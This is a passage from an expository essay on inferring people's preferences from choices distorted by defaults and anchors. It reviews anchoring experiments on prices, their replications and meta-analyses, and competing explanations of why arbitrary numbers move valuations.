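This calculation needs four assumptions. One is that the default doesn't change which plan people would rather have. That fails if employees reasonably take the default as advice from an employer who knows more than they do. It still holds if switching is a nuisance, as long as the nuisance doesn't change which plan people would like to end up in. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it is not a frame.

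The people who face each default must also be alike. Random assignment would make them alike on average. If the employer made A the default only for new recruits, and new recruits like A more than other employees do, the gap between 80% and 30% would partly reflect that difference in tastes.

The method also assumes that people who choose the same plan under either default prefer that plan. This assumption is the most vulnerable to the problems in the previous section, because the method can't detect a bias that works equally under both defaults. If some people avoid plan A only because it costs them money now and pays off later, they will choose plan B whichever plan is the default, and they will be counted as preferring B.

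Finally, the method assumes that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Suppose 10% of employees are contrarians who always do this. They account for 10 points of both the 30% who took A against the default and the 20% who took B against it. That leaves 20% who consistently choose A and 10% who consistently choose B, so two-thirds of consistent choosers prefer A, not 60%. Contrarians pull the estimate towards a half, so if the method finds a majority among consistent choosers, the true majority is at least as large. They affect the range for the whole population much more. Without any limit on the number of contrarians, the share of employees who prefer A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

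Using the consistent choosers to estimate what share of all people prefer an option also requires assuming that people who follow the default want the same things as people who don't. Goldin and Reck think this assumption will often be false. If employees who prefer A have a lot to gain from it, while those who prefer B hardly care, a larger share of the people who want A will bother to switch, and A will look more popular among the consistent choosers than it is overall.

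Making people less dependent on the default can help reveal what those who follow it prefer. Suppose the employer shortens the form for switching, after which 70% of employees take A when it is the default and 35% when it isn't. Consistent choosers of A have risen from 30% to 35% of employees, and consistent choosers of B from 20% to 30%. Of the 15% who have become consistent, only a third prefer A. This suggests that the people who still follow the default may be less likely to prefer A than the original consistent choosers, 60% of whom chose it. The inference assumes that the shorter form changed nobody's preferences and made nobody more dependent on the default.

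Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default. Enrolment was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when they had to opt out. From these figures, they calculated that 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. Groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who wanted to enrol, so 77.7% is probably too high for the whole workforce. The estimate fell to 75.0% when they assumed that consistent and inconsistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race have the same preferences, and to 69.2% in a model where people leave the default only when enough is at stake. A clear majority prefers to enrol in both estimates, but the four basic assumptions alone establish only that the share is between 49.1%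 and 85.9%.

The same arithmetic could apply to anchors. If 30% of buyers buy a £2 bar after a low anchor and 80% buy it after a high one, then on the same assumptions the bar is worth more than £2 to at least 30% of them and less than £2 to at least 20%.

### Modelling the distortion instead

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that the person has one underlying ranking and that something distorts it. If the analyst can say what the distortion is, they can use the inconsistent choices as evidence about the underlying ranking. The earlier calculation that valued the chocolates at $20 was a simple version of this approach.

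In their example, a man chooses among options a, b and c, which he always sees in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c whenever he can, and a otherwise. On Fridays he takes a whenever he can, and c otherwise. P* ranks a and c above b but doesn't rank them against each other. Suppose he is satisficing, meaning he takes the first option that seems good enough, or the best one if none does. On Mondays he passes over a and takes c, so a isn't good enough and c must be better. On Fridays his standards are lower and he stops at a. On this theory, the only ranking that fits his choices is c first, then a, then b.

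Rubinstein and Salant complain that P* usually ranks few pairs of options, and fewer as the record of choices grows. By definition, adding another frame can remove a ranking but never create one. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, also points out that trusting only the choices that stay the same across contexts can leave an observer unable to tell which snack is better for someone.

Salant and Rubinstein give an extreme example. A shopper scores each product by multiplying its value to her by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, then buys the one with the highest score. If one soap has a value of 5 and another a value of 2, she buys the better soap after seeing one advertisement for each. With three advertisements for the worse soap and one for the better, the scores are 6 and 5, and she buys the worse one. Enough advertising can make her buy any product, so P* ranks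 none of them. But an economist who knew her rule and counted the advertisements could work out that she values the better soap between two and three times as much, because two advertisements for the worse soap don't change her choice and three do.

P* can also mix what people want with what they notice. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person looks at only the first few options that catch the eye and picks the best of those. P* then ranks one option above another only if the person both likes it more and notices it sooner, so it gives liking and noticing the same weight, though only liking is a preference.

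Rubinstein and Salant describe a case in which they would conclude that someone prefers a to b even though she always ranks b above a. She ranks four options twice, once as c, b, a, d and once as d, b, a, c. Suppose that whenever she mistakenly swaps two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses the order of everything between them. If her true ranking is c, a, b, d, her first answer swaps only the neighbours a and b, and her second reverses the whole ranking. The only other true ranking that fits is d, a, b, c, which also puts a above b, so on this theory she must prefer a to b. Rubinstein and Salant give no evidence that anyone makes errors like this, but the case shows how much the conclusion can depend on the assumed distortion.

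Choices can rule out some theories of how a frame distorts choice, but not all of them. If the Monday chooser took the *last* option when nothing was good enough, instead of going back for the best, he would take b when offered only a and b on a Monday. He takes a, so that theory is wrong. But Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man whose choices fit two theories. He always splits a prize equally with his partner. He may like equal shares, or he may split it only to avoid guilt and be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize. He would make the same choices either way, even if he could hand over the decision, because handing it over to get more would also make him feel guilty.

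Bernheim therefore wants evidence about how people decide before he accepts a theory of distortion. If people pick the first names on a ballot, eye-tracking might show that they barely look at the later ones, or a quiz might show that they can't remember them. If the order has no effect when there are only two names, an economist can use choices between pairs and discard choices from long lists, even without knowing exactly what goes wrong in them. Without such evidence, he would rather leave options unranked than guess.

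This is a good answer to anyone who insists on a ranking, but it doesn't make P* more informative. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if an analyst included every conceivable frame, reversals might be so common that choices would be almost useless as a guide. The analyst would then have to discard some of those choices. How much P* leaves undecided about the chocolate bar depends on how much an anchor can actually change the price people put on it.

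## Anchoring experiments: how far arbitrary numbers move prices

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974 with questions about facts, not prices. They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked their subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. The subjects then estimated the percentage. Those who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates, although they had watched the wheel produce the number by chance.

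This effect on estimates is large and reliable. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes a later experiment on the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median estimate of 300 miles, and people who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. Researchers who repeated classic experiments of this kind with 36 separate samples found stronger effects than the original studies had.

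The river is 2,320 miles long, so both groups guessed too low, and we can check which was further out. We can't check a buyer's offer for chocolates against a known figure, which is why the question of bias or preference arises with valuations. We also can't use the river results to work out how far a number moves a price.

### Social security numbers and chocolates

Armstrong's first chocolate case comes from a real experiment. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 students in an MBA class on market research six products: two computer accessories, two bottles of wine, a design book and some Belgian chocolates. The products' average retail price was about $70, but the experimenters did not mention prices. As in Armstrong's version, each student said whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for each product,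 and then stated the most they would pay. Students could end up buying a product, though no more than one each. A random device determined whether a sale would depend on the yes-or-no answer or on the stated price, which went through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

Students whose digits were in the bottom fifth of the class offered $9.55 for the chocolates on average, and those in the top fifth offered $20.64. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were $16.09 and $55.64. The ratio of top to bottom ran from 2.16 for the chocolates to 3.46 for the keyboard. Each fifth contained only about eleven students, so these ratios are imprecise. But the digits and prices were correlated for all six products, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.52 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and chance would rarely produce correlations that strong.

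The students' prices were still orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that the general level of a person's prices depends on an irrelevant number, but the differences between those prices make sense.

They explain it by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Suppose a student whose digits are 25 would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. She could reasonably say yes or no to the ordinary wine at $25. If she happens to say yes, she has to value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent, and she does. Her later answers are all consistent with her first, even though she could have said no.

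If this is right, consistent choices are weaker evidence of a settled preference than they seem. Someone who remembers her earlier choice and sticks to it will pass economists' consistency tests even if that first choice was arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna that fits this account. People gave higher prices for larger quantities, but the difference was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced each.

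### Prices for an unpleasant noise

The students might have been unsure how good the wine was or what a trackball usually costs. So Ariely and colleagues also tested a high-pitched scream played through headphones, which has no shop price and which people can sample in full before pricing it. In one experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to it for 30 seconds. The experimenters then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for a payment of 10 cents, others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and the rest neither question. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. They went through the three lengths three times, with real noise and real money at stake each time.

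People asked for an average of 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents after none. They also asked for more when the noise was longer (28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths). The difference between the anchor groups did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds. This is evidence against the idea that people discover their true price with practice, although nothing in those rounds would have shown them that their price was wrong.

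A second experiment with 90 students used social security digits as the anchor and made the noises ten times as long. Students with digits below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76. The order of the noises also mattered. Students who began with the 100-second noise asked for $3.78, and those who began with the 600-second noise asked for $5.16, only $1.38 more for a noise six times as long. Both groups then priced the 300-second noise. The first group, which had just heard a shorter noise, raised its price to $5.56, and the second, which had just heard a longer one, lowered its price to $3.65. Both adjustments were sensible, but they left the groups almost $2 apart on the same noise.

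The anchor didn't affect how annoying the students found the noise compared with other nuisances, such as missing a bus or discovering that the milk had gone off. In another experiment, it made no significant difference to whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice, though with only 44 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. An anchor may change how people put a price on a noise without changing how much they dislike it. But anchors can also affect choices that don't involve money. In one experiment, 59 people in Berkeley had to choose between the noise and a drink made of Gatorade and vinegar. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, and those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

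Many economists expect markets to correct anchoring, so Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions, with 53 people in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. For 60 seconds of noise, people bid 67 cents on average after an anchor of 10 cents and $2.11 after an anchor of $1. Bids within each group converged over the rounds, but because everyone in a group had been given the same anchor, each group settled near its own arbitrary level.

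People might take an experimenter's anchor of 50 cents as a hint about the going rate. To test this, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 people three different noises with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three numbers, so people who were using them only as information should have ended up with similar prices. Instead, those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45. The first number evidently had a lasting effect, but this doesn't show why it had an effect in the first place. People could have taken it as a hint and then stuck to the price they had named.

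### Repeating the experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment with everyday goods in a laboratory at UCLA and found very little anchoring. They replaced the social security digits with a random computer-generated number from 0 to 99. Among 78 buyers, those with numbers in the top fifth offered $4.19 for chocolates, less than the $4.82 offered by those in the bottom fifth. The correlations between number and price were close to zero for all six goods. Among 79 sellers, those in the top fifth asked for more on average than those in the bottom fifth for every good. But across all the sellers, four of the six correlations were slightly negative, and only the one for a financial calculator was statistically significant. The researchers found no anchoring when they used gambles instead of goods.

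Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the same recording. Students asked for 20 euro cents on average after the low anchor and 25 after the high one. The 29% difference, compared with 50% in the original, was not statistically significant. Like Ariely and colleagues, they counted any price above 100 cents as 101 cents, and without that adjustment the difference disappeared.

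Researchers dispute whether this was a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) argue that the Bologna results were consistent with the original ones. The Bologna sample was so small that the true effect could be zero or quite large. Maniadis and colleagues think the two studies' margins of error overlap, but they could not compare the studies properly because the original data are lost. The Bologna experiment alone is therefore little reason to change one's mind about anchoring.

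They also make a more general argument about how much to trust a surprising result that has appeared only once. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with experiments that detect a true effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. On average, they will get 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, so only 64% of their positive results will be right. If they repeat each experiment that gave a positive result, about 6.4 true effects and 0.2 false ones will pass again, and 97% of these repeated positives will be right. One or two independent replications are therefore very informative, provided that they are large enough to detect the effect.

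In a replication, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof gave each of 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Each person said whether they would sell the wine at that price and then stated the least they would take for it. People whose rolls were in the top fifth asked for €6.74 on average, and those in the bottom fifth asked for €6.29, a ratio of 1.07. Each extra euro in the rolled price went with an extra 2 cents in the asking price, with a margin of error from a 10-cent decrease to a 14-cent increase.

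Afterwards the participants traded the wine with each other, and their valuations moved towards those of the people they traded with. Other traders' prices might have been evidence of what the wine cost in a shop, and participants responded to them even though they did not respond to the die.

Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, found anchoring with random numbers. They gave 116 students either digits from their own social security numbers or a number from a deck of 100 cards that looked shuffled, and asked what they would pay for six goods. Each extra dollar in the anchor went with an extra 19 cents in the price, and the cards had about as much effect as the digits. A follow-up with 82 students and a further experiment with 216 gave similar results. In the experiment with 216 students, though, each product had its own deck, with numbers the researchers had chosen to match what people would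 typically pay for it, so a student could reasonably have guessed that the number was related to the product's value.

| Study | Source of the number | Task | People | Average price, top fifth ÷ bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Social security digits | Buying six goods | 55 | 2.16 to 3.46 (chocolates 2.16) |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Computer | Selling six goods | 79 | 1.1 to about 3 (chocolates 1.3) |
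| Fudenberg and colleagues | Computer | Buying six goods | 78 | 0.7 to 1.5 (chocolates 0.9) |
| Yoon and colleagues | Social security digits or cards | Buying six goods | 116 | 1.26 to 1.86 (chocolates 1.26) |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Die | Selling wine | 316 | 1.07 |

Yoon and colleagues tried to explain why the UCLA buyers were unaffected. It seemed to matter whether the anchors fell among the prices people might actually pay. The type of random number, the way the researchers recruited people and whether they presented the task as a class exercise did not explain the result. In their own data, 91% of students would pay less than $25 for the chocolates, and only another 8% would pay between $25 and $75. For a keyboard, 67% would pay an amount in that range. Anchors had more effect on goods for which more people's prices fell between the low and high anchors, and the UCLA goods had,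 on average, the smallest share of such people. This explains at most part of the difference. It doesn't explain the Amsterdam result, because people there wanted about €6 for the wine and the die gave prices from €0 to €9.90.

### Combining the studies

In the meta-analysis *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price. This effect is moderate, and smaller than the early studies reported. The average was 0.21 for random numbers, 0.28 for numbers the experimenter gave without explanation, and 0.42 for numbers connected to the good, such as a price another person had supposedly paid. Squaring the correlation gives the share of price variation associated with the anchor, which is about 4% for random numbers and 18% for related ones.

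In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 results from the whole anchoring literature, not just from studies of prices. On average, answers after a high anchor were 0.825 standard deviations above answers after a low one. In a simple experiment with two equal groups, this would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.38, which is larger than the one for prices, but not by a huge amount. They also found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was random.

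Simonsohn (2015), in *"The" Effect Size Does Not Exist*, points out that an average across studies depends on which studies researchers happened to run, so neither average is "the" size of anchoring. If anchors move estimates of river lengths more than estimates of door heights, another dozen river studies will raise the average even though anchoring hasn't changed. Similarly, the 0.27 for prices would be higher if more of the 53 studies had used related anchors and lower if more had used dice. Comparing types of anchor is therefore more informative than the overall figure.

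The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether paying people for their answers reduces anchoring. Schley and Weingarten report weaker effects in studies with incentives. Li and colleagues report no discernible difference, although their raw average effect fell from 0.31 in studies with no incentives to 0.24 where an answer only had a chance of counting, and to 0.16 where every participant had at least one answer that counted. This pattern was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for other differences between the studies, such as the type of anchor. But only eight studies were in the group averaging 0.16, so their analysis could have missed a real reduction.

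Comparing separate studies is a poor way to tell whether incentives reduce anchoring, since researchers who pay for answers may also do other things differently. An experiment that varies the incentives directly is better evidence. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the same work, describes one that Schley and Weingarten ran with 1,968 people, in which incentives did not change the effect. There is also some doubt about what "incentive" covers. In a question about a river, an incentive rewards people for getting closer to the truth, but in a question about chocolates, it only commits them to the price they name. Making the sale real may not help buyers who have no settled price to find one. Incentives may reduce anchoring somewhat, but they clearly don't eliminate it, since the students in 2003 were making real purchases.

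Publication bias is another worry, because journals prefer striking results and experiments in which the anchor had no effect may never have been published. Schley and Weingarten find extensive publication bias, but the average effect stays large after they correct for it. Small studies with small effects seem to be missing from Li and colleagues' data. A formal test did not confirm this, but Li and colleagues accept that their average may be somewhat too high. Later studies have also tended to find smaller effects than earlier ones.

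Yoon and colleagues tested whether the anchoring effects reported in studies of consumer goods were flukes by looking only at the significant results. If they were all flukes, their p-values (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect) would be spread evenly below the usual cut-off of 0.05, or would bunch just under it. Of 26 significant results, 24 had p-values below 0.025, as one would expect if most of the effects were real. This is good evidence that anchors sometimes move prices, but it can't show how often they fail to, because the method excludes non-significant results.

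### Numbers that could mean something

Ioannidis and colleagues think the mixed results make sense once the studies are sorted by whether the anchor could have seemed informative. They reviewed 19 papers in which people's valuations had real consequences. The average effect was almost exactly zero when the experimenters had made it plain that the number was random, but substantial when the number was informative or people might have thought it was.

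They base the zero on only two papers, their own and the one by Fudenberg and colleagues, so it is less secure than it looks. They put the card experiments of Yoon and colleagues in a "questionable" category because the instructions didn't rule out a link between the card and the price. A reader who thinks a number from a deck of cards is obviously random would count those experiments as random, and the average would no longer be zero. Li and colleagues count social security digits as random, which helps to explain how they get 0.21 for random numbers.

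Social security digits may be questionable as arbitrary anchors because some people read meaning into them. In two earlier experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, 34% and 15% of participants said they had considered the digits informative. These participants were more strongly anchored than the rest in only one of the experiments, so a belief that the digits are informative can't fully explain the anchoring.

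Even an obviously relevant number doesn't always change what people will pay. In *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, Brzozowicz (2020) asked young women in Poland what they would pay for an unfamiliar mascara. Another participant's guess at the price, either 20 or 70 złoty, made no significant difference. The real shop price of a similar mascara, about 68 złoty, raised the average amount they would pay from 34 to 39 złoty when the question was hypothetical. In a real auction it raised the average from 27 to 31 złoty, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Brzozowicz takes this as a sign that incentives weaken anchoring, but the two increases are too similar to show that.

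Still, most of the evidence suggests that numbers move prices more when they have a connection to the good. Their correlation with prices is about twice that of random numbers, and the large experiment with the most visibly random number found almost no effect. The MBA class, where arbitrary digits doubled or tripled what people would pay, is probably not typical. If a single buyer behaved like the average members of these groups, her choices would leave her price undecided between $9.55 and $20.64 for the 2003 chocolates, but only between €6.29 and €6.74 for the Amsterdam wine. The range is probably widest when the number looks like information a sensible buyer would want.

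## Why anchors move prices, and which explanations imply a mistake

Suppose a buyer would offer $25 for some chocolates after thinking of the number 60, but $16 after thinking of 4. To decide whether either offer is a mistake, we need to know how the number affected it. The number may have changed what she believes about the chocolates, or it may have given her a price when she had none in mind. Psychologists have proposed both explanations and several others, but they have tested most of them on factual questions, such as the length of a river, so applying them to prices requires care.

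### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's later, more detailed account, people first test whether the anchor is plausible. If it isn't, they move some distance away and test again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. If the buyer finds every price from $16 to $25 plausible, she will stop at $25 on the way down from 60 and at $16 on the way up from 4.

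If more thought would have brought her to $20 whether she started from a high or a low anchor, both offers are mistakes. The first could lead her to pay $23 for chocolates worth $20 to her, and the second could make her miss the chance to buy them at $18. Bernheim's test for misunderstood options would not detect the error, because she knows what the chocolates are like but misjudges what they are worth to her.

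People do seem to adjust from numbers they come up with themselves. Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often recall 212°F, the figure for sea level, and lower it to allow for the altitude. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) found that such adjustments tend to be too small, and that people don't adjust from uncertain numbers supplied by someone else, which would rule this theory out for most price experiments. But later experiments suggested that people who want to be accurate adjust further from either kind of number if they know which way to move, according to *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017).

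Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the theory by limiting people's time. If someone moves $5 away from the anchor every two seconds, they will have moved $10 after five seconds and $20 after eight, so hurrying them should leave their answers closer to the anchor. In four studies with 898 people in total, it did not. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and a time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates were higher after high anchors than after low ones, by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, and the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. In another, 368 people answered general knowledge questions in about 4 seconds each with a limit and 10 without. The anchors had a strong effect, but the time limit made no detectable difference to it.

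Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that people under pressure may have taken their steps faster instead of taking fewer. Their studies also used factual questions and didn't reward accuracy. But the theory has failed a direct test. In a further study, people estimated distances between cities by clicking on a line, and they overshot, giving *lower* estimates after high anchors. Stopping too soon can't produce that result. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory, but they still think some other account of adjustment is the most promising way to explain anchoring.

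People may also stay close to an anchor because a distant answer feels extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons asked people to forecast the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. The last digit of each person's phone number determined how far they could move from that prediction. People limited to 6 points moved that far 44% of the time, while those allowed up to 15 moved at least 6 points 57% of the time, even though the bonuses for accuracy gave the first group more reason to go that far. In another study, everyone saw the same row of possible answers, with buttons only under the ones they could choose. People moved at least 5 points 19% of the time when the limit was 5 and 39% of the time when it was 14.

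Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people what running shoes would have to cost if delivery took two weeks instead of one day, though no money was at stake. If the buyer offers $25 because $20 feels too far from 60, she is avoiding an extreme answer for a reason unrelated to the chocolates. Avoiding extremes may often help her when she knows little, but here it could make her overpay.

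### Remembering what fits the number

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, called selective accessibility. When people consider whether the answer might equal the anchor, they look for reasons why it might, and those reasons are still on their minds when they give their own answer. The buyer might remember how good Belgian chocolate can be after considering $60, but remember the stale box she was given last Christmas after considering $4.

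This would be the clearest kind of mistake. The buyer knows things that count for and against the chocolates, but she acts on only some of them. That is a characterisation failure in Bernheim's sense, and reminding her of the rest should correct it. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results, and Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified.

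Memory can also supply an anchor without any help from an experimenter. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2020), in *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, model a consumer who compares a good with what they remember of similar ones:

perceived value = (qₙ − pₙ) + σ_q × (q − qₙ) − σ_p × (p − pₙ)

Here q is the good's quality in money terms and p is its price, while qₙ and pₙ are the quality and price the consumer remembers as normal. The weights σ_q and σ_p set how much a surprise in each matters, and they grow as the surprise gets larger. Suppose a bottle of water is worth $6 to a thirsty traveller who is used to paying $2 in town, and the airport charges $5. The quality is no surprise, but the price is $3 above normal. If that surprise has a weight of 1.5, the water's value to him net of its price seems to be 6 − 2 − 1.5 × 3 = −$0.50, so he doesn't buy it. A frequent flyer who remembers airport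 prices isn't surprised and buys the water.

In this model the first traveller makes a mistake, because buying the water would have left him $1 better off. But that conclusion depends on Bordalo and colleagues' assumption that the true value of a purchase is q − p. Another traveller might refuse the water because he resents the airport's prices. His choice would look the same, but it would be more like offering less to a rude seller.

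### Taking the number as a hint

If someone asks whether you would pay $60 for some chocolates, you might reasonably think they are good ones, because people seldom pick such numbers at random in ordinary conversation. Lieder and his co-authors therefore think it is rational for someone who knows little about a quantity to treat a number in a question about it as a clue. On this explanation, the buyer revises her beliefs about the chocolates or their usual price, then names a price that makes sense given those beliefs.

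Whether her offer is a mistake depends on whether the hint is true. If the chocolates usually cost $60 because they are excellent, she is right to offer more. If the shop made the number up, she may pay more than they are worth to her. That would be a mistake, but her reasoning may be sound, because she was misled and didn't ignore anything she knew. Her reasoning would be at fault if an experimenter had told her the number was random and she still treated it as a clue.

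This explanation fits the finding that numbers move prices more when they have some connection to the good. It also fits evidence that knowledge reduces anchoring, since people who already know the answer have little use for a hint. Lieder and his co-authors cite one set of experiments in which people who knew the subject well were immune to anchors, though in others expertise only weakened the effect.

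Hints can't explain every anchoring effect, though. In the noise experiments, the first anchor still affected prices after everyone had heard the same three numbers. And the forecasters in the basketball studies knew that their limits came from their own phone numbers, so the limits contained no information about the game.

### Changing the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that an anchor can change the number people give without changing what they think of the thing they are judging. Someone might normally estimate that a giraffe weighs 1,000 pounds. After they consider 15 pounds, 1,000 sounds like a lot, so they give a lower figure, although they imagine the same giraffe. Similarly, the buyer may name $25 instead of $20 after thinking of $60, because $25 now seems modest, although she likes the item no more than before.

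If so, her stated price has moved but the chocolates are worth no more to her than before. In a survey, this would only distort the economist's data. But under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, her answer commits her to spending real money. If the drawn price is $23, she pays $3 more for the chocolates than they are worth to her, because she made a mistake in putting their value into dollars.

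Some evidence suggests that anchors can change people's estimates without changing their decisions. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that anchors strongly affected doctors' judgements of probability but not the treatments they chose. The anchors may have changed only how the doctors used the probability scale. They may also have changed the doctors' sense of the risk, but not by enough to cross the threshold at which they would treat.

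*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor and the question involved different dimensions, as when people see a length before estimating a weight. This fits the idea that an anchor distorts one particular scale, but it also fits the hint explanation, because knowing a length is little help in estimating a weight.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* inserted twelve questions about other values on the same scale between each anchor and the estimate it was meant to affect. If numbers distort the scale, the most recent ones should matter most. But the original anchors still influenced the estimates, while the number people had considered just before answering had little effect. Scale distortion may explain some anchoring, but it doesn't easily explain an effect that persists after people have considered so many other numbers.

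### When more thought isn't worth it

Lieder and his co-authors question whether it is a mistake to stop adjusting too soon. Thinking takes time, and each further adjustment usually improves an answer by less than the one before. A sensible person stops when the next adjustment would improve the answer too little to justify the time and effort. The researchers call this *resource-rational*, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort.

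A simplified example shows how this could produce the buyer's two offers. Suppose she would settle on $20 if she thought long enough, and each step of thought halves her distance from that price. Each dollar of error costs her 10 cents on average, and each step takes effort worth 30 cents to her. Starting from 60, she is $40 away. The first step saves her $2, the second saves $1 and the third saves 50 cents. A fourth would save only 25 cents, so she stops at $25. Starting from 4, she is $16 away. The first two steps save 80 and 40 cents, but a third would save only 20 cents, so she stops at $16. She needs to know only how much further thought tends to help, not that the answer is $20.

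She was right to stop thinking when she did. But $25 is the wrong price for the chocolates, and she would accept a correction if it took her no effort. Anyone buying on her behalf who knew about the $20 should use that figure. Like the lawyer's choice of headache tablets, her offer may be sensible without being good evidence of what she wants.

A 2017 paper by Lieder and his co-authors shows that a model of this kind accounts for ten known features of anchoring, including its greater strength when people are less certain of the answer. But explaining known results is easier than predicting new ones, and the evidence on effort is mixed. The experiment in *50 Years of Anchoring* that found no effect of incentives did find an effect of mental load. Lieder and his co-authors later found that people relied more on anchors when they were penalised for taking longer, but Röseler and colleagues think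 the task was too unlike ordinary anchoring experiments to settle the matter. Their own failure to find any effect of time limits also counts against this explanation, because a person with less time should take fewer steps.

The model also doesn't explain why someone should start from a number they know to be random. Starting from a clue to the item's value makes sense, but the buyer's social security number doesn't provide one.

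### Making up a price on the spot

All these explanations are easiest to apply if the buyer has a price, such as $20, that the anchor can hide or distort. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have no such price and instead construct a preference when asked, so the way the question is put affects the answer. In experiments published in 1971, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a larger prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. If people were reporting a ranking they already had, choosing and pricing should have produced the same order.

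In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people even know if an experience is good or bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence, and he makes the chore look so attractive that his friends pay him to let them do it. Ariely tried something similar with his students, using poetry.

In the first experiment, 146 students at Berkeley were told about an upcoming 15-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. The experimenters asked half whether they would pay $2 to attend, and 3% said yes. They asked the other half whether they would attend if paid $2, and 59% said yes. They then told everyone that the reading would be free. Of the students who had been asked about paying, 35% wanted to come, compared with 8% of those who had been asked about being paid.

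In the second experiment, with 164 students at MIT, those who had first considered paying $10 for ten minutes of poetry offered on average to pay for readings of 1, 3 and 6 minutes, and offered more for longer ones. Those who had first considered receiving $10 asked to be paid, and asked for more when the reading was longer. Each group's prices were orderly, but one group treated extra minutes as a benefit and the other as a burden, so an economist who saw only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

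The students might have taken the question as a hint, since an offer of payment suggests that the poetry will be dull. In the third experiment, Ariely therefore read poetry aloud for a minute first, and each student then answered one of two questions, depending on the last digit of their social security number. Both questions were on the same page, so the students could see that they had been given theirs by chance.

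| | Considered being paid | Considered paying |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 46 | 35 |
| Willing to attend for the amount in question | 63% | 20% |
| Willing to attend for free | 9% | 49% |
| Average payment needed to attend | $4.46 | $1.13 |

Ariely and colleagues conclude that neither hints nor a wish to please the experimenter can explain the difference. Their argument is persuasive on hints, since the students had heard a sample and knew their question was random. It is less persuasive on motives, because the form implied that the professor might have to pay people to come, and a student who had just been thinking about payment had more reason to hold out for money. The groups were also small, and the payments in the first two experiments were hypothetical.

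The size of the digit made no difference once the experimenters controlled for which question it led to. A student who considered paying $8 valued the reading about as much as one who considered paying $2. The experiment shows that a question can change whether people treat something as a benefit or a burden, but it isn't evidence that higher numbers produce higher prices. Scale distortion can't easily explain the result, because agreeing to attend for free doesn't require expressing a feeling in dollars.

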